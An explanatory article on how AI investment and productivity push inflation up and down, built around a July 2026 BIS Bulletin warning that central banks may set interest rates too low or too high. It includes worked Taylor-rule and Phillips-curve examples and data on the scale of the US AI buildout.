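# How AI pushes inflation up and down, and the July 2026 BIS warning on interest-rate errors

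## What the BIS economists warned of in July 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) can push inflation both up and down. Companies that build data centres and buy chips add to aggregate demand (total spending on an economy's output), and this tends to raise prices. If AI also lets people produce more per hour of work, the economy can supply more, which tends to hold prices down. The spending is already large, but the extra supply may take years to arrive, and nobody knows how much there will be. Central banks have to set interest rates in the meantime.

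On 28 July 2026 four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta, Enisse Kharroubi and Matthias Rottner, published *AI and the global economy*, a six-page paper in the BIS Bulletin series (No 130). They argued that AI moves demand and supply at the same time, so central banks can misread the state of the economy and set interest rates too low or too high.

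The BIS, founded in 1930 and based in Basel, is a bank for central banks. Sixty-three central banks own it, and their countries together produce about 95% of world GDP. It provides them with banking services, gives them a place to confer and does economic research, but it sets no country's interest rate. The Bulletin's warning about interest rates has four authors, and no central bank has signed it. A notice at the front states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its members, though much of the press coverage attributed them to the BIS. The institution's views are probably similar. The authors thank its general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, for comments, and a month earlier its annual report, BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), had listed persistent inflation and the sustainability of AI investment among four "pressure points" in the world economy.

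Other shocks were moving prices at the time. US inflation was still above target, and American firms were passing on part of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. The war that began with US-Israeli strikes on Tehran on 28 February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil and gas. By June, global inflation had risen by half a percentage point, although oil prices had fallen back significantly.

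### How an interest rate steers inflation

A central bank directly controls one interest rate, the rate on very short-term loans between banks. When it raises that rate, commercial banks charge more for mortgages and business loans and pay more on deposits. Some households then put off buying a house or a car, and some firms drop projects whose expected return no longer covers the cost of borrowing. Share and house prices tend to weaken, which makes their owners feel poorer, and the currency tends to strengthen, which makes imports cheaper. As spending slows, firms find it harder to raise prices and have less reason to offer higher wages. A rate cut has the opposite effects. Either change takes a year or more to have its full effect, so the central bank has to act on where it thinks the economy is going.

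It also has to judge how much spending is too much. Economists measure that against potential output, the output an economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. The output gap is the distance between the two, as a percentage of potential:

output gap = 100 × (actual output − potential output) ÷ potential output

If an economy can sustain output of 1,000 and is producing 1,020, the output gap is +2%. Firms are running overtime and bidding against each other for workers, and inflation tends to rise. When the gap is negative, some workers and machines are idle, and inflation tends to fall.

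The other benchmark is the natural rate of interest, or r* ("r-star"). It is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which desired saving equals desired investment, so that policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If r* is 1% and people expect 2% inflation, a policy rate of 3% is neutral, but it would stimulate the economy if r* were actually 2%.

A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 puts these pieces together. In a general form it reads:

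policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

No central bank follows the rule mechanically, but it helps show where mistakes come from. A one-percentage-point error in r* moves the recommended rate by one point, and a one-point error in the output gap moves it by half a point.

Nobody can observe potential output, the output gap or r*. Statistical offices measure only actual output, so economists estimate potential by drawing a smooth trend through past output, or by adding up workers, capital and an assumed level of productivity. They infer r* from how spending and inflation responded to past interest rates. These methods rely on past data, and economists revise the estimates, sometimes years after the decisions that relied on them. This is tolerable in calm times, when the benchmarks move slowly, but Aldasoro and colleagues think AI may be moving them now.

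### From the spending boom to blurred signals

Their argument begins with investment in data centres, semiconductors and related infrastructure, which has reached about 1% of GDP in the most exposed economies. A data centre under construction uses concrete, chips, power equipment and electricians' time but produces nothing until it opens, so for its first year or two it only adds to demand. The companies that build data centres have outspent the cash their businesses generate, so they now borrow more of the money from bond markets and private credit funds (lenders outside the banking system).

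Trade spreads the demand unevenly across countries. Korea, Chinese Taipei, Malaysia and Singapore export chips and other AI goods, whose prices have risen faster than the prices of what these economies import. Their terms of trade, export prices divided by import prices, have therefore improved. Real GDP measures the volume of production, so it doesn't capture this gain, but the gain raises national income and what people can afford to buy. Countries that import the equipment for their data centres pay the higher prices, and their terms of trade have tended to weaken, which can reduce their purchasing power.

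Share prices are the remaining source of demand. AI companies' valuations have risen, and households that own shares spend more when their wealth grows, which economists call the wealth effect. The BIS economists see this effect mainly in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in the euro area.

Productivity gains from AI could ease these pressures on prices by raising potential output. Workers in experiments complete certain tasks much faster with generative AI. Among studies of whole economies, the middle estimate is that AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The BIS economists treat this as only a possibility. Gains on single tasks may not carry over to whole firms, and the benefit may build slowly because firms often have to reorganise their work before they gain from a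 new technology.

AI could also lower inflation without making the economy more productive. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more and spend less. They may also accept smaller pay rises because they think their bargaining position has weakened. Either response would bring disinflation, a fall in the rate at which prices rise, even if potential output stayed the same.

The BIS economists expect that AI could push inflation up first and pull it down later, as productivity gains broaden and supply adjusts. They think a modest upward effect may already be visible. Households that expect to be richer may increase their spending years before their incomes rise, which would add to the early upward pressure on prices. But fear of unemployment could hold spending back immediately, so the order is not certain. The economists do not commit to a net effect on inflation, which they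 expect to vary between countries and over time.

A central bank cannot tell from GDP growth alone whether an economy is overheating. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year when its central bank expected potential output to grow by 2%. If the extra growth comes from a burst of data-centre building and stock-market spending, the output gap has widened by about a point and the economy is closer to overheating. If AI has raised potential growth to 3%, the gap has not moved. In *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, a Reuters report on the day of publication, Jones wrote that heavy AI investment may look like overheating even where part of it adds to long-run capacity, and that productivity gains may hide growing demand pressure.

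A rise in unemployment usually indicates spare capacity, but AI makes this sign less reliable too. If firms want workers with AI skills and the unemployed lack them, vacancies and unemployment can rise together. Part of the rise in unemployment would then reflect a higher natural rate, the rate consistent with stable inflation, and cutting interest rates would do little to reduce that part. Inflation is the most direct evidence, but it responds late, and in 2026 tariffs and energy prices were also affecting it.

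### A rate too low, or a rate too high

A rate error happens when a central bank misjudges demand, potential output or r* and so sets its policy rate too low or too high. The authors' term is "policy miscalibration". They describe two forms:

- If the central bank overestimates the improvement in supply, or underestimates the rise in underlying demand, its policy may stay too loose.
- If it underestimates the improvement in supply, or overestimates demand, its policy may be needlessly tight.

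The first mistake feeds inflation, while the second needlessly reduces output and employment. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a central bank could accidentally cause a recession.

Taylor's rule shows how large the interest-rate error could be. With inflation at 3%, a target of 2% and r* at 1%, the rule gives a rate of 4.5% if the central bank believes AI has raised potential output enough to close the output gap. If potential output has not risen and the true gap is +2%, the rule gives 5.5%, so the bank's rate is a point too low. If the bank instead believes the gap is +2% when AI has closed it, its rate is a point too high. These numbers are only illustrative, but a two-percentage-point error in estimating the output gap is plausible.

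The example assumes that r* stays constant, but it may not. When capital becomes more productive, firms want to invest more at any given interest rate, which tends to raise r*. In simulations in the BIS annual report, r* rises in both scenarios where AI delivers lasting productivity gains. In another, where automation takes so much income from workers that consumer demand collapses, r* rises at first and later falls below its old level. If lasting productivity gains from AI really have closed the 2% gap but have also raised r* from 1% to 2%, the recommended rate is 5.5%, the same as with no productivity gain. So a central bank could be right that AI has expanded supply and still be wrong to cut rates because of it. The Bulletin mentions that AI may alter the natural rate of interest but does not work through this complication, which seems important for anyone who treats higher productivity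 as a reason to cut rates.

The BIS economists also don't say which mistake is more likely, and they give no probability for either. They spell out the case in which policy is too loose and give the opposite case half a sentence.

The demand could also disappear. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that expectations about AI may be too optimistic, in which case share prices could fall, credit could tighten and investment could drop. If a central bank had raised rates to cool the boom, they would then be too high for the slump. The higher rates might even help cause the slump, since they can set off a fall in asset prices after a long period of risk-taking. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the damage would spread. Hernández de Cos told a conference in September that much of the funding behind the boom remained "opaque and interconnected", according to The Star's *AI boom poses new financial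 stability risks, BIS head says* (2026).

### The advice

The Bulletin contains a one-sentence recommendation, directly after the description of the two errors: central banks may be less likely to make such mistakes if they move gradually and let the data guide each step. The sentence is hedged and doesn't cover whether any central bank should raise, cut or hold rates, which may be why Jones reported that the BIS "stopped short of making policy recommendations". A Chinese account the next morning, 中财网's *暗示美联储？国际清算银行：AI时代通胀趋势难辨 小心政策失当！* (2026), repeated the point. But the sentence is still advice about how to act under this kind of uncertainty, and it rules out some choices, such as a series of large cuts in anticipation of a productivity boom that hasn't yet appeared in the figures.

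A gradual, data-dependent central bank changes interest rates in small steps, often a quarter of a percentage point, and decides each step on the latest evidence without committing to a path in advance. If it has misjudged potential output, the mistake is still small when the next figures arrive, and it can stop or reverse course.

The approach has drawbacks that the paper does not discuss. AI has made the data harder to read, so a central bank that waits for more of it may still be unable to tell a demand boom from a rise in potential output. Small steps may also be too slow to correct a large error. If demand is outrunning supply, inflation can climb while the bank raises interest rates gradually, and households and firms may come to expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices. The BIS made a similar point about the energy shock in June. It said that central banks can reasonably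 look past a temporary rise in prices, but that the case for doing so weakens the longer the shock lasts, and that memories of the inflation that followed the pandemic are still fresh.

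## What economic models predict

In economic models, AI can raise or lower inflation in the first years, depending mainly on whether people expect the productivity gain. If they do, they spend some of the extra income before the economy can produce the extra goods, and inflation rises. If the gain surprises them, supply grows first and inflation falls.

Most of this research uses New Keynesian models, a type common at central banks. These models describe households, firms and a central bank with a few equations. Households decide how much to spend and save based on their current and expected future income. Firms change their prices only occasionally, so higher costs feed into inflation gradually. The central bank sets its interest rate by a formula much like Taylor's. Economists then add a rise in productivity and calculate how output, inflation and the interest rate move over the following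 years.

### A gain that people expect

Suppose people learn this year that AI will make the economy more productive in five years' time. Nothing about production has changed yet, but in the model several things happen:

1. Households realise that they will earn more later. They would rather have a steady standard of living than a lean present and a rich future, so they save less or borrow, and spend some of the future income now.
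2. Firms have to meet the extra orders with the technology they already have. They pay for overtime, compete for workers and run their equipment harder, so each additional unit costs more to make.
3. Firms that are due to change their prices raise them. They know they may not get another chance for months, so they allow for future costs too, which brings some of the inflation forward.
4. The natural rate of interest, r*, goes up, because households now need a stronger reason to wait. If the central bank leaves its own rate alone, policy has become looser without anyone deciding to loosen it.
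5. When the productivity gain finally arrives, it lowers firms' costs and pulls inflation down.

A hypothetical household shows how strong the first step can be. It earns 100 a year, expects to earn 110 from the sixth year onwards, and plans over 30 years. If it could borrow freely at no interest and wanted to spend the same amount every year, it would spend about 108 straight away, raising demand by about 8% with no increase in output. Real households can't borrow like this and few plan so far ahead, which is the main reason to doubt the size of the effect.

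The July Bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues points out that spending can rise even if households don't foresee the boom. If investors foresee it, share prices rise, and households spend more because they are wealthier (the wealth effect).

### A gain that nobody foresaw

If AI starts to raise output per hour before anyone has planned for it, each unit takes less labour to produce. Costs fall, and firms resetting their prices raise them by less than they otherwise would. Households have slightly higher incomes this year but expect no further gains, so they increase their spending only modestly. Potential output therefore grows by more than demand, and inflation falls.

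Interest rates also respond differently when a gain is unforeseen. Economists at the Chicago Fed, one of the US Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks, explain that the natural rate doesn't change, because nobody has a reason to bring spending forward. The central bank's formula still produces a lower policy rate, but only because inflation has fallen relative to its target.

### The BIS simulations

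*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a BIS working paper from April 2024, compares the two cases in one model. Aldasoro and Gambacorta, who also co-wrote the Bulletin, wrote the paper with Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees. Their model uses US data to divide the economy into industries that buy from and sell to one another, and gives each industry its own productivity gain from AI.

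To decide how much AI should raise productivity in each industry, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used an existing index of exposure to AI. The index is based on a survey about whether ten applications of AI, chosen to cover its most likely uses, relate to 52 abilities that people use at work. The scores for abilities give a score for each occupation, and the mix of occupations gives a score for each industry. Finance and insurance score among the highest, and farming, forestry and fishing among the lowest. In the version of the paper they presented at the Bank of Spain in October 2024, AI raises productivity growth for ten years, and the level of productivity stays higher afterwards.

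When nobody in the model anticipates the later gains, inflation falls at first. Firms then invest more, incomes rise, and demand overtakes supply, which leads to moderate inflation. The policy rate also drops at first and later rises above its starting level. When households and firms foresee all the gains, inflation rises immediately, but the economy ends up in the same state.

In the simulations, the effects of AI also depend on which industries it improves, and the path of inflation is especially sensitive to this. For the same rise in overall productivity, output grows twice as much if the gains go to industries that make consumer goods instead of investment goods. An industry's own exposure to AI poorly predicts its long-run output growth, because changes in total demand and in the prices of its inputs matter more. The industries whose output grows most also have the largest falls in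 prices and in hours worked.

In 2024, BIS economists thought AI's productivity gains were more likely to come as a surprise. That year's BIS annual report based this on earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and lowered inflation at first. The 2026 Bulletin instead says the standard models suggest that AI "tends to be inflationary", because households spend in anticipation of higher income. The change is reasonable, because a productivity boom is hard to call unforeseen when companies are borrowing to build for it and investors have already bid up the shares.

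The foresight case fits 2026 badly in one respect. Households in the model consume more at the expense of investment, so investment takes time to pick up, whereas in the actual boom it came early and was very large. The prediction of early inflation may still be right, but much of the pressure would then come from companies building data centres, not from consumers as in the model.

### Goolsbee's case for early overheating

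Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, has made the most direct case that central banks should worry now. At a monetary policy conference at Stanford in May 2026, he presented simulations from a standard New Keynesian model (summarised by the host, the Hoover Institution, 2026). He argued that an unexpected productivity boom calls for lower interest rates and an expected one for higher rates, and he put AI in the expected category. Surveys show that people anticipate gains of roughly one percentage point a year for a decade, so most of the boom is still ahead, and households that believe in it have a reason to spend before the economy can produce more.

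In his simulations, the outcome is also worse if the central bank waits for inflation to appear before it acts. This conflicts with the gradual approach that the BIS economists recommended two months later. However, Goolsbee agreed in the discussion that uncertainty about AI's effect on productivity might be a reason to wait and see. This is a large concession, because the central bank in such a simulation knows that the boom is coming, unlike a real one.

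Goolsbee had introduced the argument earlier that week at another conference. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) quotes him warning about "counting-the-chickens type of behavior" and describes his reasoning as a reply to Kevin Warsh, who was about to become chair of the Federal Reserve and had argued that AI's benefits to supply justified low rates. Later in May, Reuters reported Goolsbee as adding that a supply shock such as higher oil prices makes the problem worse. The shock reduces what the economy can produce now, while people who expect an AI boom still want to spend their future income early.

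By November, Goolsbee was giving more weight to investment. He named two forces that could "easily overheat the economy": data centre construction and consumers spending in anticipation of future wealth (Schneider, 2026, *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge*). With data centres included, his argument depends less on households being far-sighted.

The simplest foresight models also assume that when households spend early in expectation of higher output, that output arrives. Goolsbee often speaks of "hype", which can be wrong. If people spend in anticipation of gains that never come, the economy gets the early inflation without the later easing, then slumps when they realise their mistake and cut back.

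### What weakens the early inflation

Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, thinks the foresight case exaggerates. In *AI and monetary policy*, a speech a colleague delivered for him in Rome on 6 July, Lane (2026) used that case as his benchmark but called its assumption about what people know "hardly realistic". He gave several reasons why households would be slow to spend.

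Habit is one reason households may raise their spending slowly. If people judge their standard of living against what they are used to, a sudden jump in spending satisfies them less than a gradual rise. Another reason is precautionary saving, because a richer economy doesn't guarantee a richer household. The invented family that could afford to spend 108 might stay at 100 if it feared that AI would take one of its jobs before the sixth year. Lane also expects people to learn about the gains while they are happening and to adapt their spending slowly. He concludes that the early inflation would then be "strongly diminished".

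The effect on demand also depends on who receives the gains. If AI mainly makes workers more productive, and they have the bargaining power to share the gains, wages rise and workers spend most of the increase. If it mainly raises the return on capital, the income goes to shareholders and other owners, who tend to be richer and save a larger share. For example, if workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 40, moving one dollar from workers to owners reduces demand by 50 cents.

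The BIS working paper gives some reason for caution here, because its results barely changed when AI improved only labour or only capital in the model. The two views are probably compatible. Lane's argument depends on owners saving more than workers, and a technology can favour capital without that difference in saving having much effect in a particular model.

Displaced workers also reduce demand because they spend less until they find new work. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, argue that the more the skills for new jobs differ from those for the old ones, the longer this takes, so the disinflation is stronger and lasts longer. Some workers may never find another job without retraining.

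At the extreme, automation could shrink the market for what it produces. Each firm gains by replacing workers with machines, but those workers' wages paid for other firms' products. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper from October, examines automation on a scale that raises investment's share of output. As the consumer market shrinks, AI innovation could lose the returns that justified it, which would restrain AI itself as well as prices. Investment could also boom while consumer demand stayed weak, so strong total spending would not prove that households were spending ahead of their incomes.

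John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, has studied how long people take to notice a change in productivity growth. In a speech in Reykjavík on 28 May, Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, called this "the recognition problem". US productivity growth averages just over 2% a year but has swung between −2% and 7%, so a few good quarters tell forecasters little about the trend. In past episodes they took several years to recognise a shift fully. Williams found that a simple statistical filter reproduces their behaviour well. The filter revises the estimated trend by a fixed share of each surprise:

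new estimate = old estimate + share × (latest growth − old estimate)

Suppose the share is 0.1 a year (an invented figure), and true growth jumps from 1.5% to 3% and stays there. After one year, the estimate has risen only to 1.65%. After five years, it is still about 2.1%.

Williams then used the New York Fed's model of the US economy to compare slow and immediate recognition. With slow recognition, people treat each good year as a one-off. Consumption and investment both grow faster, interest rates rise only later, and lower business costs hold inflation down for a sustained period. With immediate recognition, inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and inflation-adjusted interest rates rise at once. Hours worked also dip and investment drops sharply, the opposite of what usually happens in productivity booms. Williams takes this as evidence that recognition is slow.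 If the new technology has to be built into new equipment, as information technology usually is, slow recognition also produces a large investment boom and an earlier rise in interest rates.

Foresight produces inflation in the BIS paper, but even immediate recognition of faster productivity growth doesn't in Williams's simulation. Timing probably explains much of the difference. In Williams's simulation, the faster growth has already begun when people notice it, so supply rises along with demand, whereas people in the BIS foresight case know about gains that are still years away. The choice of model also matters. Williams mentions Federal Reserve staff simulations, prepared for the February 2000 meeting of the Fed's interest-rate committee, in which demand responded more strongly than supply to faster productivity growth in the near term.

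Williams said he would avoid speculating about AI, and his evidence applies to it only partly. The forecasters he studied were slow to notice a change that had already happened, whereas investors in AI have acted on a change they think is about to happen, without waiting for productivity statistics. Slow recognition may describe most households well, but not investors. How much early inflation to expect therefore depends on how far ordinary consumers share investors' view of AI, and how much the shareholders among them spend.

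### A worked example

A simple relation, which economists call a Phillips curve, links these arguments to inflation:

change in inflation = slope × output gap

The slope measures how strongly inflation responds when output moves away from potential. All numbers in the following example are invented. The slope is 0.2, so an output gap of 1% raises inflation by 0.2 percentage points over a year. Without AI, the gap would be zero. The figures for AI show output relative to what it would have been in the same year without AI.

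In year one, data centres and shareholders' spending add 1.0% to demand, and AI adds 0.2% to potential output:

0.2 × (1.0 − 0.2) = +0.16 percentage points

In year three AI adds 1.2% to demand, but firms have learned to use it and potential output is 1.5% higher:

0.2 × (1.2 − 1.5) = −0.06 percentage points

Inflation rises in year one but falls in year three, even though AI adds more to demand in year three, because supply grows even faster. A steeper slope would make both changes larger but could not reverse the direction of either. The relation gives changes in inflation, so the effects accumulate. If demand and supply matched in year two, inflation at the end of year three would still be 0.10 points higher than at the start of year one.

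The same arithmetic gives the size of a rate error. Suppose a central bank believes that AI has raised potential output by 1.0% when it has really raised it by 0.3%. The bank thinks the economy has more room than it does, and its estimate of the output gap is 0.7 percentage points too low. If its policy rule responds to the gap with a coefficient of 0.5, it sets its interest rate too low by:

0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 percentage points

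This is slightly more than one ordinary rate change. With a slope of 0.2, the overlooked part of the gap would raise inflation by only 0.14 points in the first year, which the bank could easily attribute to energy prices or tariffs. The bank might therefore take a long time to discover the mistake.

Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed and New York University, sets out a fuller version of this example in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (2026). In that version, inflation depends on the output gap, firms' input costs, their efficiency and the inflation they expect. Inflation can therefore rise even when the output gap is zero, for instance if AI makes firms compete for scarce chips and specialist engineers. By the same reasoning, AI lowers inflation in the short run only if it raises firms' efficiency by more than it raises their input costs.

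Efficiency may even fall at first, because a firm that adopts AI has to train staff, clean up its data and redesign its work, which takes people away from production. Lenzu warns of a kind of stagflation (inflation with weak output) if these adoption costs push prices up while optimism about AI inflates a bubble in share prices. Higher interest rates would restrain inflation but could burst the bubble, while lower rates would support share prices but add to inflation.

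AI could also change the slope, which measures how strongly inflation responds to costs. In Lenzu's framework, the slope depends partly on how often firms change their prices, and software can make those changes cheaper. Suppose AI reduces the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a given quarter from 75% to 65%. If firms discount future profits at a typical rate and nothing else in the formula changes, inflation's response to costs would more than double. But AI may also strengthen large firms that consider their competitors when setting prices, which would weaken the response. Lenzu concludes that theory alone cannot determine whether the slope will rise or fall.

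### What AI does to the natural rate

An error in r* moves the rate in Taylor's rule twice as far as an equal error in the output gap. In the model that Lenzu uses, the natural rate has a simple form:

r* = impatience + σ × expected growth of potential output

Impatience is the return people would need to postpone spending even if they expected no growth. Sigma (σ) measures how strongly they want to even out their spending over time. If σ is 1 and AI raises expected annual growth by half a percentage point, r* rises by half a point, because people who expect to be richer need a higher return before they will save.

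According to the Hoover Institution, Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff told its conference that he doubted AI is disinflationary at all, because the Federal Reserve determines inflation over the long run. He thought the important question was how AI affects the inflation-adjusted interest rate, and he expected higher productivity to raise it.

How long r* stays higher depends on whether AI raises the level of productivity once or makes it grow faster for good. Lane describes the first case as an S-shaped curve, in which firms adopt AI slowly, then quickly, until most of them have it and the extra growth stops. In the second case, AI improves research, so each round of discoveries helps produce the next. The table compares the two cases using invented numbers, with potential output growing by 2% a year without AI, AI adding half a percentage point, and σ equal to 1.

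| | One-off rise in the level | Permanently faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of potential output, years 1–10 | 2.5% a year | 2.5% a year |
| Growth of potential output after year 10 | 2.0% a year | 2.5% a year |
| Change in r*, years 1–10 | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Change in r* after year 10 | none | +0.5 points |
| Extra output after 30 years | about 5% | about 16% |

The two cases look identical for ten years, and a central bank would have to raise its estimate of r* in both. After that, it would need to lower the estimate again only in the first case. A bank that had wrongly assumed permanently faster growth would then keep its interest rate half a point too high.

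Other forces could hold r* down. People who don't know whether AI will raise their income or end their career save more. If the gains from AI go to people who already save a lot, total saving rises further. Lenzu adds that AI may concentrate profits in a few dominant firms and so discourage investment elsewhere. Each of these raises saving relative to investment, which lowers the interest rate that balances the two.

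The effect may also differ between regions. Lane describes a future in which AI production stays in the United States, and AI spreads faster in China than in Europe. European investors would send capital to those two countries, and Europe could earn good incomes from AI with little investment at home, which would lower r* in Europe. He also discusses a possible path, from work by the economist Ricardo Caballero, in which optimism feeds an investment surge and interest rates are high at first, then fall sharply once capital is abundant and most income goes to owners who save it. A loss of confidence along the way could cause a crash.

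Lane and Lenzu both conclude that AI's net effect on r* is uncertain, but the risk to policy is clearer. A central bank that considers only the extra supply from AI could easily both overestimate potential output and miss a rise in r*. In the worked example, the central bank set its rate 0.35 percentage points too low because it overestimated potential output. If AI had also raised r* by 0.5 points without the bank noticing, the total error would have been 0.85 points.

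### What the models cannot settle

The models show what follows from an assumption, but economists have to choose the assumptions that determine whether inflation rises or falls. The most important is how much of the future gain from AI people are already acting on. The BIS working paper models two extremes, no anticipation and full anticipation, and the reality in 2026 is presumably in between. Investors seem to expect large gains. Many households may expect higher incomes from AI, fear for their jobs, or give it little thought.

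Economists also have to choose when the productivity gains begin, how large they are and how long they last. The BIS simulations assume that they last ten years. If the gains began later, demand would have more time to run ahead of supply. Economists must also choose how income is divided between workers and owners, and how much equipment firms must buy before they see any benefit. For a single country, the share of that equipment bought from abroad also matters, since imports create demand for foreign producers.

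The results also depend on how the central bank is assumed to behave. In the simplest New Keynesian model, a bank that moved its rate exactly in line with r* would keep the output gap at zero and inflation on target, whether or not people expected the productivity gain. Much of the early inflation in simulations like these therefore occurs because the policy rule doesn't follow r* closely enough. This is realistic, since real central banks can't observe r*, but it means that forecasting AI's effect on inflation partly requires forecasting how well central banks will respond.

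Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the result. In year three of the worked example, AI added 1.2% to demand and 1.5% to potential output, and inflation fell. If it had added only 1.1% to potential output, inflation would have risen by 0.02 points. Economists cannot estimate potential output precisely enough to detect that difference of 0.4% of output, even years later.

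## What investment, trade and wealth data show about demand

Demand is easier to measure than potential output. Companies publish what they spend on data centres, and customs offices record imports and exports of servers. It is harder to estimate how much of this spending goes to a country's own workers and factories, and how much other spending it replaces.

### How large the boom is

US spending on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for IT products has reached 0.8% of GDP, and the Australian figure is above 1%, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. US GDP is about $33 trillion a year, so 0.8% is roughly $260 billion.

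These percentages show the level of spending, but growth depends on how fast that level changes. If a country's data-centre spending rises from 0.5% to 0.8% of GDP in a year, it adds about 0.3 percentage points to that year's growth in demand. If it stays at 0.8% the next year, it adds nothing to growth. But builders still need as many electricians, so the pressure on prices may continue.

The Bulletin also reports that the industry expects global AI investment to grow from $500 billion today to $3–4 trillion by 2030. The larger figure could be an annual rate or a cumulative total. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* attributes a figure of the same size to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, and plots it as the total for 2025 to 2030. That total would average $500–670 billion a year, little more than today's rate, and already seems too low. The five largest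 American builders (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $200 billion in 2024, and forecasters expect them to spend almost $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Local opposition could slow these companies down. Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026) reports that American voters passed restrictions on data centres in 44 places in November 2026.

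Nobody has a precise figure for AI investment alone. Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that company totals include other investment. At Amazon, usually the largest spender, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns warehouses and a delivery network. The totals can also miss AI spending, because these companies increasingly lease data centres that others built.

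The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Its first estimate was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending. In the first estimate, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment, which includes servers, at 37.4%. AI investment was not the only source of growth, since consumer spending rose at a rate of 3.8%, according to Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

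Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew 5.8%, faster than GDP. Economists often use this total to gauge underlying demand because it leaves out erratic items such as inventories. But it counts every imported server in full, so it overstates the demand on American producers.

### How much of the demand goes abroad

Statisticians add up GDP from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

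Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because other items, such as investment, already include them. If a company builds a data centre for $100 million, including $60 million for imported servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. The other $60 million is demand for workers and factories in the countries that made the servers.

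Soto and colleagues made this calculation for the whole US economy. They added up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised GDP growth (the gross figure for 2026 is the sum of the other two):

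| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross contribution of the spending | +0.75 | +1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | +0.14 | +0.73 |

In late 2025, about four-fifths of the boost went abroad. In early 2026 the share was closer to two-fifths, and the remaining 0.73 percentage points made up about a third of the quarter's 2.1% growth.

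Each contribution is approximately the category's share of GDP multiplied by its annualised growth. If computers are 1% of GDP and purchases grow by 9% in a quarter, they contribute about 1% × 4 × 9, or 0.36 percentage points. Some imported computers go to households, so the Fed economists counted only part of the trade in computers. They assumed that this part equals capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods traded. If a country imports $100 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, they count 62.5% of its computer imports.

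The net figures are probably still too high because the spending side includes software and power lines unrelated to AI, while the import side covers only computers and their parts. Those make up about half of AI-related imports, according to Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed. The rest includes electrical, networking and cooling equipment. Waugh found that AI-related products rose from 15% of all US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Bove (2026) reported in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* that the 2025 US trade deficit would have been almost $200 billion smaller without that surge.

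About 90% of the equipment that US high-tech sectors buy comes from abroad, mostly from East Asia, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026). The share is about 60% after subtracting US exports of high-tech equipment, according to the paper's chart data (*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data*, 2026).

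Estimates of AI's share of US growth vary widely, partly because they treat imports differently. Gizmodo collected several for 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. The St. Louis Fed put AI-related investment at 39% of growth in the third quarter. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero".

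Estimates of AI's share of US growth depend on what is counted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, first counted all information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction, which made up 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers and software gave 44%. After he subtracted net imports of computers and chips, adjusted for their rising prices, 36% remained. A cruder comparison in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) sets investment in equipment and software against imports of computers and semiconductors, and the two roughly cancel out in most recent quarters.

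AI's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. If AI contributes one percentage point, that is half of 2% growth but a quarter of 4% growth, even though the demand on builders and suppliers is the same. AI's contribution in percentage points is therefore more useful for judging inflation. Based on evidence from 2026, it is probably somewhat over half a point for the United States, with large swings between quarters.

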